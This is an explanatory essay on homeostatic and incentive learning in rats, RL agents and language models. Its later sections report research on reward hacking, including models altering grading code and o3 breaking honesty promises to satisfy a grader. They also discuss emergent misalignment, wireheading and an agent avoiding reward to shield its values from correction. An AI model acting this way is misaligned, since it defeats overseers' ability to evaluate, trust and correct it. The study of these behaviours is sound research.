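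Dayan and Berridge consider two explanations for the sugar-water lever. The first is that when an animal plans an action, its model may take the outcome's value from memories of consuming it, so a thirsty rat without such memories has no value to use. The second, from a 2005 theory by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, is that the rat's planning system does have the new value, but the estimate is uncertain because the bodily state is unfamiliar. The more certain system controls behavior, so the habit system, which stores only old values and isn't affected by the change of state, stays in control until tasting the sugar water reduces the uncertainty. Both explanations fit the lever results, but neither obviously fits the flap results, since opening the flap is also an action that leads to food. The uncertainty theory could perhaps explain the difference if predictions become more certain closer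 to the food.

### Reward as the repair of a shortage

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning* defines reward by what an outcome does for the body. Each need has an ideal level, and an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to that level. The version that Duriez and colleagues apply to salt is

reward = D(level before) − D(level after)

where D, the *drive*, grows as the level moves away from the ideal. As a simple case, let D be the squared distance from an ideal of 10, and let a drink add 4 units of salt. For a rat already at 10, D rises from 0 to 16 and the reward is −16. For a rat at 4, the drink raises the level to 8. D falls from 36 to 4, so the reward is +32. The same drink is bad in one state and good in the other, without a separate rule for each.

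The rat can't measure what a drink will do to its blood, so the model uses an estimate based on taste. This estimate starts at an innate value above zero and improves with experience, so simulated rats that are new to both salts like lithium as much as sodium. The modellers gave the two salts the same starting estimate, so this result isn't strong evidence for the theory.

In this model, the agent updates an action's value only after taking the action, so a changed reward doesn't automatically change its first choice. An agent that had learned a value of −16 for drinking the salt solution would keep avoiding it after becoming short of salt, until it happened to try some. This matches the results for the sugar-water lever but not for the salt cue. If the agent predicted the drink's effect and calculated the reward before acting, it would choose the salt solution at once, but it would also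 choose the sugar-water lever as soon as it was thirsty. The theory explains why needs change rewards, but it requires a further assumption about when an animal calculates the reward before acting.

Recordings of dopamine neurons show a similar gap between outcomes and cues. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, these neurons became less active than usual when rats with enough salt tasted a salty solution. When the rats were short of salt, the neurons responded to the solution even more strongly than to sugar. It is less clear whether they respond to a cue in the same way. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) describes an experiment by Cone and colleagues in which rats learned about a salt cue while their salt levels were normal. When these rats were later short of salt, dopamine rose when the salt arrived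 but not when the cue appeared. However, in rats that saw the cue but got no salt, Robinson and Berridge found signs of greatly increased activity in the region that contains dopamine neurons.

Van Swieten and Bogacz propose a rule that could reconcile the two results. They multiply the expected amount of salt, V, by a motivation m, which is positive in a shortage and negative when the body has too much. Rats learn V at a rate proportional to m². The model sets m to 0.2 for rats near their ideal level and 2 for rats in a shortage, so rats near the ideal learn 100 times more slowly. They hardly learn that the cue predicts salt, and the cue has little effect on them later. But if salt is strongly unwelcome, with m at −1, the rats do learn what the cue predicts, and changing m to 2 immediately makes the cue attractive. The rats in Robinson and Berridge's study may have learned more because their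 salt water was so unpleasant. Testing this would require training rats with weak and strong salt under otherwise identical conditions.

### Why the flap might differ from the lever

Another explanation assumes that the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One kind is a general estimate of how well things are going, like a critic's value. The other consists of specific predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to reach the mouth. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive these predictions along with signals about the body's state. When the body is short of salt, the circuits respond to a prediction of salt by making whatever the animal is doing or considering more attractive.

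On this view, specific predictions fade much faster than general value with each step back from the outcome. Suppose a drink is worth 10, and a rat has to press a lever, walk to the tray, open the flap and drink. If general value keeps 90% of its strength at each step back, it is 9 at the flap and 7.3 at the lever. If the specific prediction keeps only 30%, it is 3 at the flap and 0.27 at the lever. The innate circuits receive a clear signal at the flap, but the rat has to rely at the lever on general value, which it learned in its old state. The salt cue resembles the flap, because the squirt arrived the moment the cue lever withdrew.

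A 1995 study by Balleine, Dickinson and colleagues found that incentive learning made only a slight difference to actions just before the food and a bigger difference to earlier actions. Cues show a similar pattern. Dayan and Berridge report that changing the value of food immediately affects responses to a cue paired directly with the food, but has less effect on responses to a cue that the animal learned about only through the first cue.

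This explanation is consistent with an experiment that Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983, even though the rats in it pressed a lever more the first time they were made short of salt. Earlier, some of the rats had got salt water by pressing and plain water for free, while others had got plain water by pressing and salt water for free. Both groups pressed equally often, so the shortage had apparently made them more active in a place where they had tasted salt, rather than making them press in order to get it.

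| Explanation | Salt cue | Sugar-water lever | Flap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive salience (Zhang and colleagues) | Fits, if κ changes for salt alone | Not covered | Fits only if the flap counts as a cue |
| Predicted taste (Dayan and Berridge) | Fits, with an innate link to bodily state | Fits, if actions depend on remembered tastes or the habit system is more certain | Needs a reason why the flap differs |
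| Homeostatic reward, with values updated after acting | Fails | Fits | Fails |
| Homeostatic reward, calculated before acting | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| General value plus fast-fading bodily predictions | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last explanation, that specific predictions fade quickly, fits best, but results like these suggested it in the first place, so they can't also test it. The difference could also arise because the flap smelled of food, or because a salt shortage has a stronger innate circuit than thirst for sugar water. A better test would leave a gap of several seconds between the salt lever and the squirt during training. If specific predictions fade quickly, rats trained this way should be much less attracted to the lever when they first run short of salt.

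### An agent with one value for each need

The designer of an artificial agent can get the salt result with a small change to ordinary TD learning. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, divide reward into types, such as food and water, and have the agent learn a separate value for each type. Each value has its own TD error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γ × Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

The agent combines the values only when it has to choose:

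V(s) = Σ mᵢ × Vᵢ(s)

Here rᵢ is the amount of reward type i, and mᵢ is how much the agent currently needs it. Suppose that in the toy maze, A now holds 4 units of salt and 1 of sugar, and B holds 2 units of sugar. An agent that stores these values for each turn at S gets the following results when m stays at 1 for sugar and changes from −1 to 1 for salt.

| Turn at S | Salt value | Sugar value | Total with enough salt | Total when short of salt |
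|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | −3.6 + 0.9 = −2.7 | 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The agent goes right while it has enough salt, but goes left on its first choice after running short. An ordinary critic would have stored only −2.7 for left, so it couldn't have separated the salt from the sugar.

These stored values are successor features in which each feature is a type of reward, so the method needs much less memory than a full successor table. In a grid of 36 squares with three types of reward, it stores 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for a table of expected visits between squares. It also has the weaknesses of successor features. The agent has to relearn a route's salt value if the amount of salt at the end changes, and its stored values depend on its past policy. Millidge and colleagues therefore overstate the method when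 they say it instantly gives the optimal values for new needs.

They report that the model reproduces the behaviour in the salt experiment. It can do this because the designer has specified that a shortage makes m positive for salt, which an innate circuit would do in a rat. But the model wouldn't reproduce the sugar-water result. If sugar water counted as water, the agent would favour the lever as soon as it became thirsty. This would be an advantage for a robot, but it means that rats probably don't use the simple version of the method for every action.

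Some evidence suggests that brains represent different types of reward separately. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of dopamine neurons and found that some responded more to pictures predicting banana and others to pictures predicting juice. The data came from 19 neurons in one monkey, and the researchers call the test preliminary.

### Wanting what someone else wants

A fixed list of needs can't explain why people value medals or stamps. Rigoli asks how something neutral becomes an *acquired incentive*, which a person or animal values for itself and not only as a way to get something else. The first of two ways he proposes is *conditioned reinforcement*, in which a neutral stimulus gains value from repeated pairing with a reward such as food.

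Rigoli's main evidence is a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a cue came before sugar water, and the experimenters then put them off the sugar water by making them sick. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that they valued the cue for itself, since they no longer wanted what it had predicted. But an ordinary critic would produce the same behaviour. The cue would keep its stored value, which would be enough to reinforce the lever press, until the rat experienced the cue followed by the sugar water it now disliked. The experiment shows that the cue's value had become independent of the sugar water, but not that the rats' reward function had changed.

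The other process is *imitative incentive learning*, in which an individual adopts the incentives that someone else pursues. In the toy maze, an agent that sees another repeatedly go through the door to C might come to value C without entering it or seeing what the other agent got there. The film-watching agents, by contrast, learned values from recordings that included the rewards, though they didn't know the actions. Rigoli suggests that such imitation evolved because it makes social learning more useful and cooperation easier.

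Learning what an outcome is worth by watching another individual can go wrong when that individual has different needs. An animal with enough salt would gain nothing from copying one that was short of it. An observer can also mistake a means for an end. A child who sees a parent carefully keeping receipts might start to treasure receipts, although the parent wants them only for a tax return.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an observer has adopted another agent's incentive or has inferred that it can get something useful. An observer that goes to place C because it expects food there is still pursuing food. If it loses interest after learning that C is empty, it valued C only as a means to food. If it keeps going there, it may have come to value C for itself, but the experimenter would have to rule out that it is acting on a stored value it hasn't yet corrected.

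## Do language models learn in this way?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, with its answers as the actions. Unlike a rat, it can learn what earns reward by reading about it, and in some experiments such reading has changed a model's behaviour before it received any new reward. But a model often can't use a fact it learned in one task for a different task unless the original text is in its prompt. There is only weak evidence for some researchers' claim that language models benefit from unrewarded practice, as Tolman's rats did.

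### Facts that work in only one direction

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, define latent learning as learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful for a different one later. This is broader than the definition from the maze experiments because the later task can differ in any way, not only in what it rewards. They argue that most AI systems can't do this kind of learning.

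The sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" illustrates the problem. A model trained on this sentence can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" If the sentence is in its prompt, it can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" Without it there, the model usually gets the second question wrong. Researchers call this failure the *reversal curse*.

To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a model from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The training text contained 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them, so the model had plenty of evidence that facts can be reversed. It could recall those 200 facts in their original direction, and it could reverse a fact that was in its prompt. But when it had to reverse the 200 facts from memory, its accuracy was close to zero.

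A similar failure would matter in the toy maze, because prioritised sweeping has to look up which turn leads to L to carry a changed value from L back to S. A model that had learned "left at S leads to L" could predict the result of going left but might not be able to do this backward lookup. A program can search a table of transitions in either direction, but a neural network may have learned them in only one direction.

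The cause seems to be that language models train by predicting each word from the words before it, so a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" never has to predict "Plato" from "Aristotle". In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) instead trained models to restore words hidden anywhere in the sentence. On the same kind of invented facts, accuracy on reversals rose from near zero to between 99.5% and 100%. The improvement disappeared if the first entity was never hidden.

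However, the models had not learned a general way to reverse facts. Inside the networks, a fact and its reversal were about as far apart as unrelated facts or facts that merely shared an entity, which suggests that the new training made the models store the reversal as a second fact. The researchers looked only for simple, linear links between the two, so a more complicated link could exist. They also tested Gemma-3 4B, which had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text. It also scored near zero on reversals after standard training, so the problem isn't limited to small models trained from scratch.

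### Objects passed on the way to somewhere else

Lampinen and colleagues also built a test that resembles the rat experiments more closely. An agent moves through a maze of small rooms containing 20 objects and receives an instruction to reach one of them. During training, 15 of the objects serve as goals. The agent often passes the other 5 but is never instructed to go to them. The researchers then test whether it can find those 5 when instructed to.

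One version of the agent learned from images by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes, and another learned by imitating the best routes in 100 mazes. Both were much worse at reaching the 5 new goals than the 15 familiar ones, and some of their successes probably came from wandering until they saw the object. The reinforcement learning agent also had to reconstruct the images it received, so its training required it to represent the objects in some way, but it had not learned to represent them in a form that helped it navigate.

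Hindsight relabelling could help here because it treats each object the agent passed as if it had been the goal. But the designer would have to decide during training which objects might matter later. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about adding reversed facts to a language model's training text, which works for the questions the designer thought of.

### Putting the old experience back in the prompt

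Their alternative is to store past experiences whole and retrieve the relevant one when the agent needs it. The model received between three and seven earlier episodes or documents along with the current task, and in most tests some were irrelevant. With this help, it could reverse most of the 200 facts. In the mazes, retrieval clearly made the agents better at reaching new goals, but they were still much worse at this than at reaching familiar ones.

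This was an *oracle* retrieval system, meaning the experimenters made sure the supplied episodes included a useful one. In the imitation version of the maze, every retrieved episode came from the same maze, included the target object and began at or near the agent's current position. The results therefore show that the old episodes contained enough information to solve the task, but not that an agent could find the right episode among thousands by itself, which may be the harder problem.

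The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. Some of the original training documents contained a fact together with its reversal, so the model could practise inferring one from the other. A model trained without these documents reached only about 12% accuracy with retrieval, and about 6% in a similar test with secret codes. Retrieving irrelevant documents didn't help, so the benefit didn't come simply from seeing more text.

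Associations sometimes let a model get the right answer without retrieval. If its training text mentions that many other birds have wings, it can guess that eagles do, even if no sentence states this. In one test, a model without retrieval did fairly well using such clues, and its scores fell when the researchers reduced the clues. Ordinary text is full of them and often states the same fact in both directions, so a large commercial model would probably fail less often than these experiments suggest.

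### Practice in which every answer counts as good

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a result closer to Tolman's. They trained some models first without rewards and then with them, and compared them with models rewarded throughout.

Their method is based on an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm gives each answer an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers, only the first is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the others about −0.6. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. A separate penalty keeps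 the model close to a reference copy.

In the unrewarded phase, nobody checks the answers, and every advantage is set to 1. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
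| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models improved without rewards, and all six did slightly better with both phases than with rewards throughout. The second result is weaker because two of the tests are very small. Scores move in steps of 3.3 points on AIME24 and 2.5 points on AMC23, consistent with 30 and 40 problems. Qwen 1.5B's lead of 3.1 points comes mostly from solving three more problems on AIME24 and two more on AMC23. Without these two tests, training with both phases still leads by 0.6 to 1.8 points for five models, but trails by about 2.5 points for Llama 3B.

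The comparison may also favour the two-phase models because they trained for longer. The settings give 500 steps for each kind of training, so a model that went through both phases would have trained for twice as long unless the researchers adjusted for this. The table also uses each model's best average score. Choosing the best result after seeing the test scores inflates every method's score, and a method with more training has more chances to produce a lucky high score.

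### Was the practice really unrewarded?

Setting every advantage to 1 has a different effect from giving no reward. If four answers all earn the same reward, none is better than average, so GRPO would normally favour none of them. An advantage of 1 treats all four as better than average, so training pushes the model towards making each one more likely.

These changes would cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, except that the objective also divides each answer's contribution by its length. For the first update after each batch of answers, the average effect is the same as giving a reward of 1 divided by the number of tokens. An answer of 100 tokens would get a reward of 0.01, and one of 200 tokens would get 0.005. The "unrewarded" phase therefore contains a small reward for brevity, much as the early maze experiments may have included a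 reward that nobody counted. This could help a model that often rambles until it reaches the length limit, although it isn't clear how much it contributed to the improvement.

Xiong and colleagues offer a different explanation, with a proof that unrewarded training can't make the model worse than the reference copy. The proof assumes that, compared with the reference, the model producing the answers already favours better tokens. Suppose the reference chooses the right token 50% of the time and the current model 70%. If the algorithm limits increases to 20% per update, the formula in the proof gives an updated probability of 64%. This is better than the reference but worse than the current model. (One line of the proof claims that the update is also at least as good as the current model, which this example contradicts.)

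At the start of training, the current model and the reference are normally identical, so the formula returns the same model. The theorem therefore can't explain why scores rose during the unrewarded phase. The cause must be something the theorem leaves out, such as the division by length or the effects of training on a limited sample of answers.

Training a model on its own answers may make it more consistent. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and various wrong answers otherwise. If training leads it to settle on its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 100%. But if the right answer appears 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50%, its accuracy falls to zero. This *sharpening* improves performance only where the model's most common answer is already right.

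Another possibility is that the models learned to present their answers in a form that the scoring program recognised. The Llama prompts did not specify an answer format, while the Qwen prompts did. Unrewarded training raised the Llama models' scores by 4.3 to 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by no more than 3. Oddly, Llama 8B also started with a lower average than the smaller Llama 3B. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, Llama 8B scored 23.0 and Llama 3B scored 45.6. The larger model may have solved many problems without getting credit for them. Scoring its original answers with a more lenient program would show whether it did.

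The results on computer-use tasks are also mixed. A small Qwen model chose the right type of action 38.3% of the time on one test before training and 67.3% after the unrewarded phase. A larger one improved only from 55.7% to 57.7%, and its scores fell slightly on several other tests. The best result for two-phase training came from the small model on web tasks, where it got 87.1% of steps right, compared with 73.9% when it was trained with rewards throughout. But it had already reached 81.3% without any rewards. Since training with rewards throughout did worse than training without them, the reward rule probably didn't match what the test measured.

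Even if the gains are real, they are poor evidence of latent learning. A rat exploring a maze finds out where each corridor leads, but these models had only questions and their own answers, with no feedback on whether the answers were right. They were like an agent in the toy maze that strengthened every turn it took without recording where the turn led. Such an agent might choose more consistently without learning anything more about A or B.

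A better test would vary the reward after the unrewarded phase. If that phase taught the model something general about mathematics, the model should also learn faster when rewarded for a different skill, such as finding the mistake in someone else's solution. If the phase only strengthened the model's existing habits, it should help much less when the new task requires different habits.

### Learning a fact from documents and acting on it

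*Out-of-context reasoning* means using information from training documents that isn't in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the first demonstration, by Lukas Berglund and colleagues in 2023. They trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, which replies in German. When they prompted the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the prompt didn't mention the language.

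Models can sometimes reason in the other direction too. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about fictional chatbots and then used them to infer which chatbot had produced a set of examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

These results seem to conflict with the failures on reversed facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that associations may explain the successes, since "Pangolin" and "German" occurred together in training. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that associations also explain some false beliefs, because a model may link two things whether or not one causes the other. A model can therefore act on something it has read without having worked out its implications.

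Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on text about what earns reward will change its behaviour before it receives any. They did this work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and reported it in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request, such as altering the tests that grade a program instead of writing a program that works.

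The team generated two sets of documents about a fictional world, one in which Claude always tries to maximise reward and hacks whenever it can, and another in which it does what users want and never hacks. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. The table shows how often two models hacked, and how often they reasoned about getting reward, in tasks that encouraged hacking.

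| Model and behaviour | Before | After documents about a Claude that hacks | After documents about a Claude that never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The effects were fairly small and didn't appear in every model. Model L, from the same series as XL, didn't hack more after reading that Claude hacks. The most serious behaviour, trying to replace the grading code, was very rare. After brief further training that rewarded only the format of its answers, Haiku did this in 0.09% of programming tasks if it had read about a Claude that hacks, compared with 0.02% if it had read neither set of documents.

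More realistic training removed the attempts to replace grading code and nearly all of the increase in deception. Smaller effects on ordinary reward hacking and political flattery remained after some kinds of training, especially reinforcement learning. Training on example answers from another source removed more of these effects, probably because the model wasn't learning from its own answers.

The documents also affected how some models learned later. After training only to be helpful, none of the models reasoned about reward often. The researchers then gave them tasks in which hacking earned reward. All the models hacked more, but those that had read about a Claude that hacks also reasoned about reward much more than the others. A model's ordinary behaviour may therefore not show everything it has learned from what it read.

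It is unclear whether these models were acting on information about reward. The documents stated that hacking was the most efficient way to get reward, but also that Claude always hacks. A model that identifies as Claude could hack simply because the documents said Claude does, just as the Pangolin model replied in German.

### Two copies with opposite information

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed a test that avoids this problem. Their documents described what a *grader* (the program that scores a model's answers) would reward, but not how any model behaved. They cite a similar 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which a model learned from documents what reward models prefer and behaved accordingly.

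Another difficulty is that a model that learns what the grader rewards may assume that users want the same thing. The team saw this happen in early experiments, so they trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the leaders of OpenAI want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies read about the same two goals, so a difference in behaviour should show whether they were following the grader or the leaders.

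In one test, researchers gave two versions of OpenAI's o3 model a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise they had made to be honest with a supervisor. The versions were saved at different points during reinforcement learning, and neither had any safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
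|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is the clearest evidence that a language model can pass a kind of reward revaluation test by reading. Neither copy received any reward for keeping or breaking promises after it read the documents, so the later version must have combined what it had read about the grader with its understanding of what would finish the task. Comparing two copies given opposite information serves much the same purpose as Adams and Dickinson's comparison of rats that had learned to dislike different foods.

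The 87% figure doesn't mean the documents taught the model to break promises, because it had done so about as often before reading them. The large change came from documents in which the grader rewards honesty. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

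The documents also affected harmless choices in programming tasks, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As o3's training progressed, it increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders, although the strength of this trend varied between tasks. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, choices shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points in a version trained to hack rewards. How much a model uses information about reward therefore depends partly on what its earlier training rewarded.

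Learning from documents takes a lot of text. For the programming preferences, each copy read about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, to learn two opposing preferences. Even then, the models sometimes failed to recall the information during a task. By contrast, Tolman and Gleitman's rats changed their choice after a single session in another room. A prompt could give a language model the same information in one sentence, but the researchers avoided this because the model might recognise the test and choose whatever the researchers seemed to want.

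### When a stated belief doesn't guide later learning

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a case in which documents changed what a model said about reward but did not have the intended effect on what it learned. The paper builds on earlier evidence of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model rewarded for hacking also begins to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by helping malicious people. Telling the model in its prompt that hacking is acceptable during training can prevent this.

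Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the same message beforehand. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix faults in their tests. Afterwards, the model's answers were more favourable to hacking, even when the researchers argued against it. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could earn reward only by cheating.

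The documents didn't protect the models. After learning to hack, models that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with between 0.25 and 0.36 for models that had not. If the documents made no difference, such a complete separation would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Part of the increase was present before the models learned to hack, but only in one test, and the result held without that test. By contrast, a prompt with the same message kept the scores of models that had not read the documents at about the level of models that never learned to hack.

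This fits the pattern in the reversal experiments, where models could use information in the prompt but not the same information from training. The explanation may be different, though, because Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents describing hacking as harmless strengthened an existing association between hacking and misbehaviour. If so, training on more text about hacking could make the problem worse, whatever its message.

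Documents worked better when they created a new association. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views. After the model learned to hack, it also expressed those views. As in Brogden's experiment with the bell and the light, the two things were linked first, and training on one then changed the response to both.

Even successful links may not last. Jose and Stastny cite another 2026 study, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, which used documents to influence a model's values before its final training. The effects often disappeared during that training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

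## Does learning that an outcome is rewarded make an agent pursue it?

After reading documents about what a grader would reward, the later version of OpenAI's o3 changed its behaviour to match. Not every agent would do this, because an agent can predict that an outcome would bring reward without choosing a plan because of that prediction. A person can avoid a drug because they are sure it would feel wonderful.

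In most tasks, behaviour doesn't reveal whether an agent is pursuing reward. If a cleaning robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, a robot that pursues reward and one that pursues tidy rooms will behave the same way unless they can get the reward without tidying. The extreme case is *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A capable enough program could alter its sensors so that it always receives 1, and would then have no reason to play well.

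### What training strengthens

Since 2022, AI safety researchers have debated an argument that trained agents will not usually pursue reward for its own sake. The argument mainly concerns model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. In the actor's update rule, reward affects only whether the action just taken becomes more or less likely, and by how much. A reward therefore strengthens whatever computations in the network led to that action. If a robot is rewarded after it sees rubbish, picks it up and drops it in the bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to carry it to the bin. Training strengthens reasoning about reward only if that reasoning helped produce the action.

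Suppose a person delivers the reward by pressing a button that the robot could reach but has never touched, so no update has strengthened the tendency to press it. If the robot, while exploring, would press the button in one episode out of a million, it has only about a 10% chance of pressing it at least once in 100,000 episodes. The robot may still learn, by watching the person, that the button produces reward. According to the argument, this knowledge alone wouldn't make the robot press the button, because its past choices didn't depend on such knowledge.

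Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best possible policy, which people sometimes cite as evidence that agents will seek reward, assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Training does select agents that get a lot of reward, but this doesn't show that they seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward. This is a good reason not to infer an agent's goal from its training score, but it doesn't show which goal the agent will have.

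The argument is compatible with the possibility that an agent may press the button by accident, get a reward and become more likely to press it again. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes PPO agents that earned reward by reducing simulated needs, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning. When the researchers added an action that reset those needs for a small penalty, the agents learned to use it and stopped solving their task. Solving the task was still the best policy under that reward, so the agents were following a habit that reward had strengthened rather than maximising reward. The researchers then found a better reward function by automated search, but a reset action with no penalty ruined learning under that one too.

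### Agents that plan for reward

An agent that scores plans by predicted reward is the clearest exception. It can choose to press the button without ever having pressed it, if it predicts that doing so would bring a large reward. It could base that prediction on a description or on the button's resemblance to something familiar. Animals can also pursue an outcome that has never rewarded them, as the rats did when they approached the salt lever. Defenders of the 2022 argument accept that a theoretical agent that compared all possible plans by predicted reward would wirehead. They are less sure about practical agents, in which search may determine only part of each decision.

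Critics also point out that model-free training can produce a network that responds to changes in reward without further training, like the recurrent network that learned to find the better of two levers. If that network also had an input showing which lever was currently rewarded, it could learn to choose the right lever without first trying the wrong one. The same algorithm can produce a network without memory that keeps pulling whichever lever it was trained on, so knowing that training strengthens past computations isn't enough to tell whether the resulting network will track reward.

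Choosing the lever that is rewarded is still different from pursuing the reward signal. During training, pulling the lever that has been producing reward and making the reward signal as high as possible require the same choices. To tell these two goals apart, an experimenter would have to offer the network a way to raise the signal without using either lever. The evidence that the Sokoban agent plans doesn't show which goal an agent pursues either, because that agent's rewards never changed.

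Part of the disagreement comes from using "agent" for both the training algorithm and the policy it produces. The algorithm searches for policies that earn a lot of reward, but the policy it finds may pursue something other than reward. If tampering with the reward is possible, some of the highest-scoring policies will do it. Whether training finds them depends on how widely it searches and how easily a network can learn to tamper.

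Small errors in the reward create a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose human raters slightly prefer confident answers to correct ones. A model that tries to be correct might get an average reward of 0.90, while one that works out what the raters like gets 0.95. An agent could avoid a few rare situations in which the action with the highest reward isn't the one that does the task best, but it can't avoid a difference that occurs in almost every task. Training would keep favouring the model that works out what the raters like, unless something else in the training method favoured the one that tries to be correct. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that tracking the grader is a reliable way to get high reward under almost any reward function.

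The argument is also weaker for language models than for agents that start with random weights. A language model's pretraining text already covers rewards and graders, so the model may reason about them from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that reasoning. The researcher who made the argument accepted this point in 2025. The o3 results are consistent with it, since the model's behaviour depended increasingly on the grader's supposed preferences as training progressed.

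### Avoiding a reward to keep one's values

An agent that can foresee how a reward would change it might deliberately avoid that reward. In an example from the same debate, an agent likes raspberries but predicts that eating blueberries would bring a much higher reward. It avoids blueberries because eating them would make it stop caring about raspberries.

Suppose the agent values a raspberry at 1 and a blueberry at 0, and expects a reward of 10 for each blueberry. It knows that each reward moves its value for that fruit a tenth of the way towards the reward. One blueberry would raise the value of blueberries to 1 and a second would raise it to 1.9, so the agent would then choose blueberries every time. If it has 100 meals left, eating a raspberry at each is worth 100 by its present values. Eating two blueberries would lead it to eat blueberries at the other 98 meals too, and all 100 are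 worth nothing by those values. The agent therefore keeps eating raspberries, although it knows that blueberries would bring more reward.

If training instead compared whole agents at the end of each episode and kept those with the most reward, the same agent would have a reason to eat blueberries. It would score badly if it refused them, and training would replace it with an agent that preferred blueberries. It could keep its preference for raspberries by eating blueberries only to get a high score. An agent's best way to preserve its values therefore depends on how training changes it.

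In both cases, the agent needs a fairly settled goal, an accurate understanding of its own learning and some control over what it experiences. An agent early in training is unlikely to have all three. Such behaviour isn't necessarily good for the designers, because an agent with a faulty goal could use it to protect that goal from correction.

### One button, three agents

The toy maze shows how differently agents can use the same information. Suppose A holds 4 food pellets and B holds 2, and the agent has always received a reward of 1 per pellet. C is behind the unopened door at L. It has no food but contains a device that makes the reward sensor read 10. Three agents receive an accurate description of C.

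| Agent | What it does with the description | Value of going left, then to A | Value of going left, then to C | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a critic trained only on visited states | Nothing, because its learning rule can't use it | 3.6 | 0, its starting value | A |
| Plans with a learned reward predictor | Predicts a reward of 10 at C | 3.6 | 9 | C |
| Plans by its current values, which are for food | Predicts a reading of 10 but no food at C | 3.6 | 0 | A |

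The critic and the food-valuing planner both lead to A, but for different reasons, so accidentally opening the door would affect them differently. Each time the agent with the critic did so, its sensor would read 10. At a learning rate of 0.1, five such accidents would raise the door's value to 4.1, above the 4 for going on to A, and the agent would then choose C. This would take about 500 arrivals at L if it opened the door by accident on 1% of them. The food-valuing planner would still go to A after such accidents, provided they didn't change what it values.

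The two planners use different formulas, which Everitt and Hutter give for a single choice. An agent that plans for reward calculates

value of a = Σ P(s|a) × P(r|s) × r

and one that plans by its own values calculates

value of a = Σ P(s|a) × u(s)

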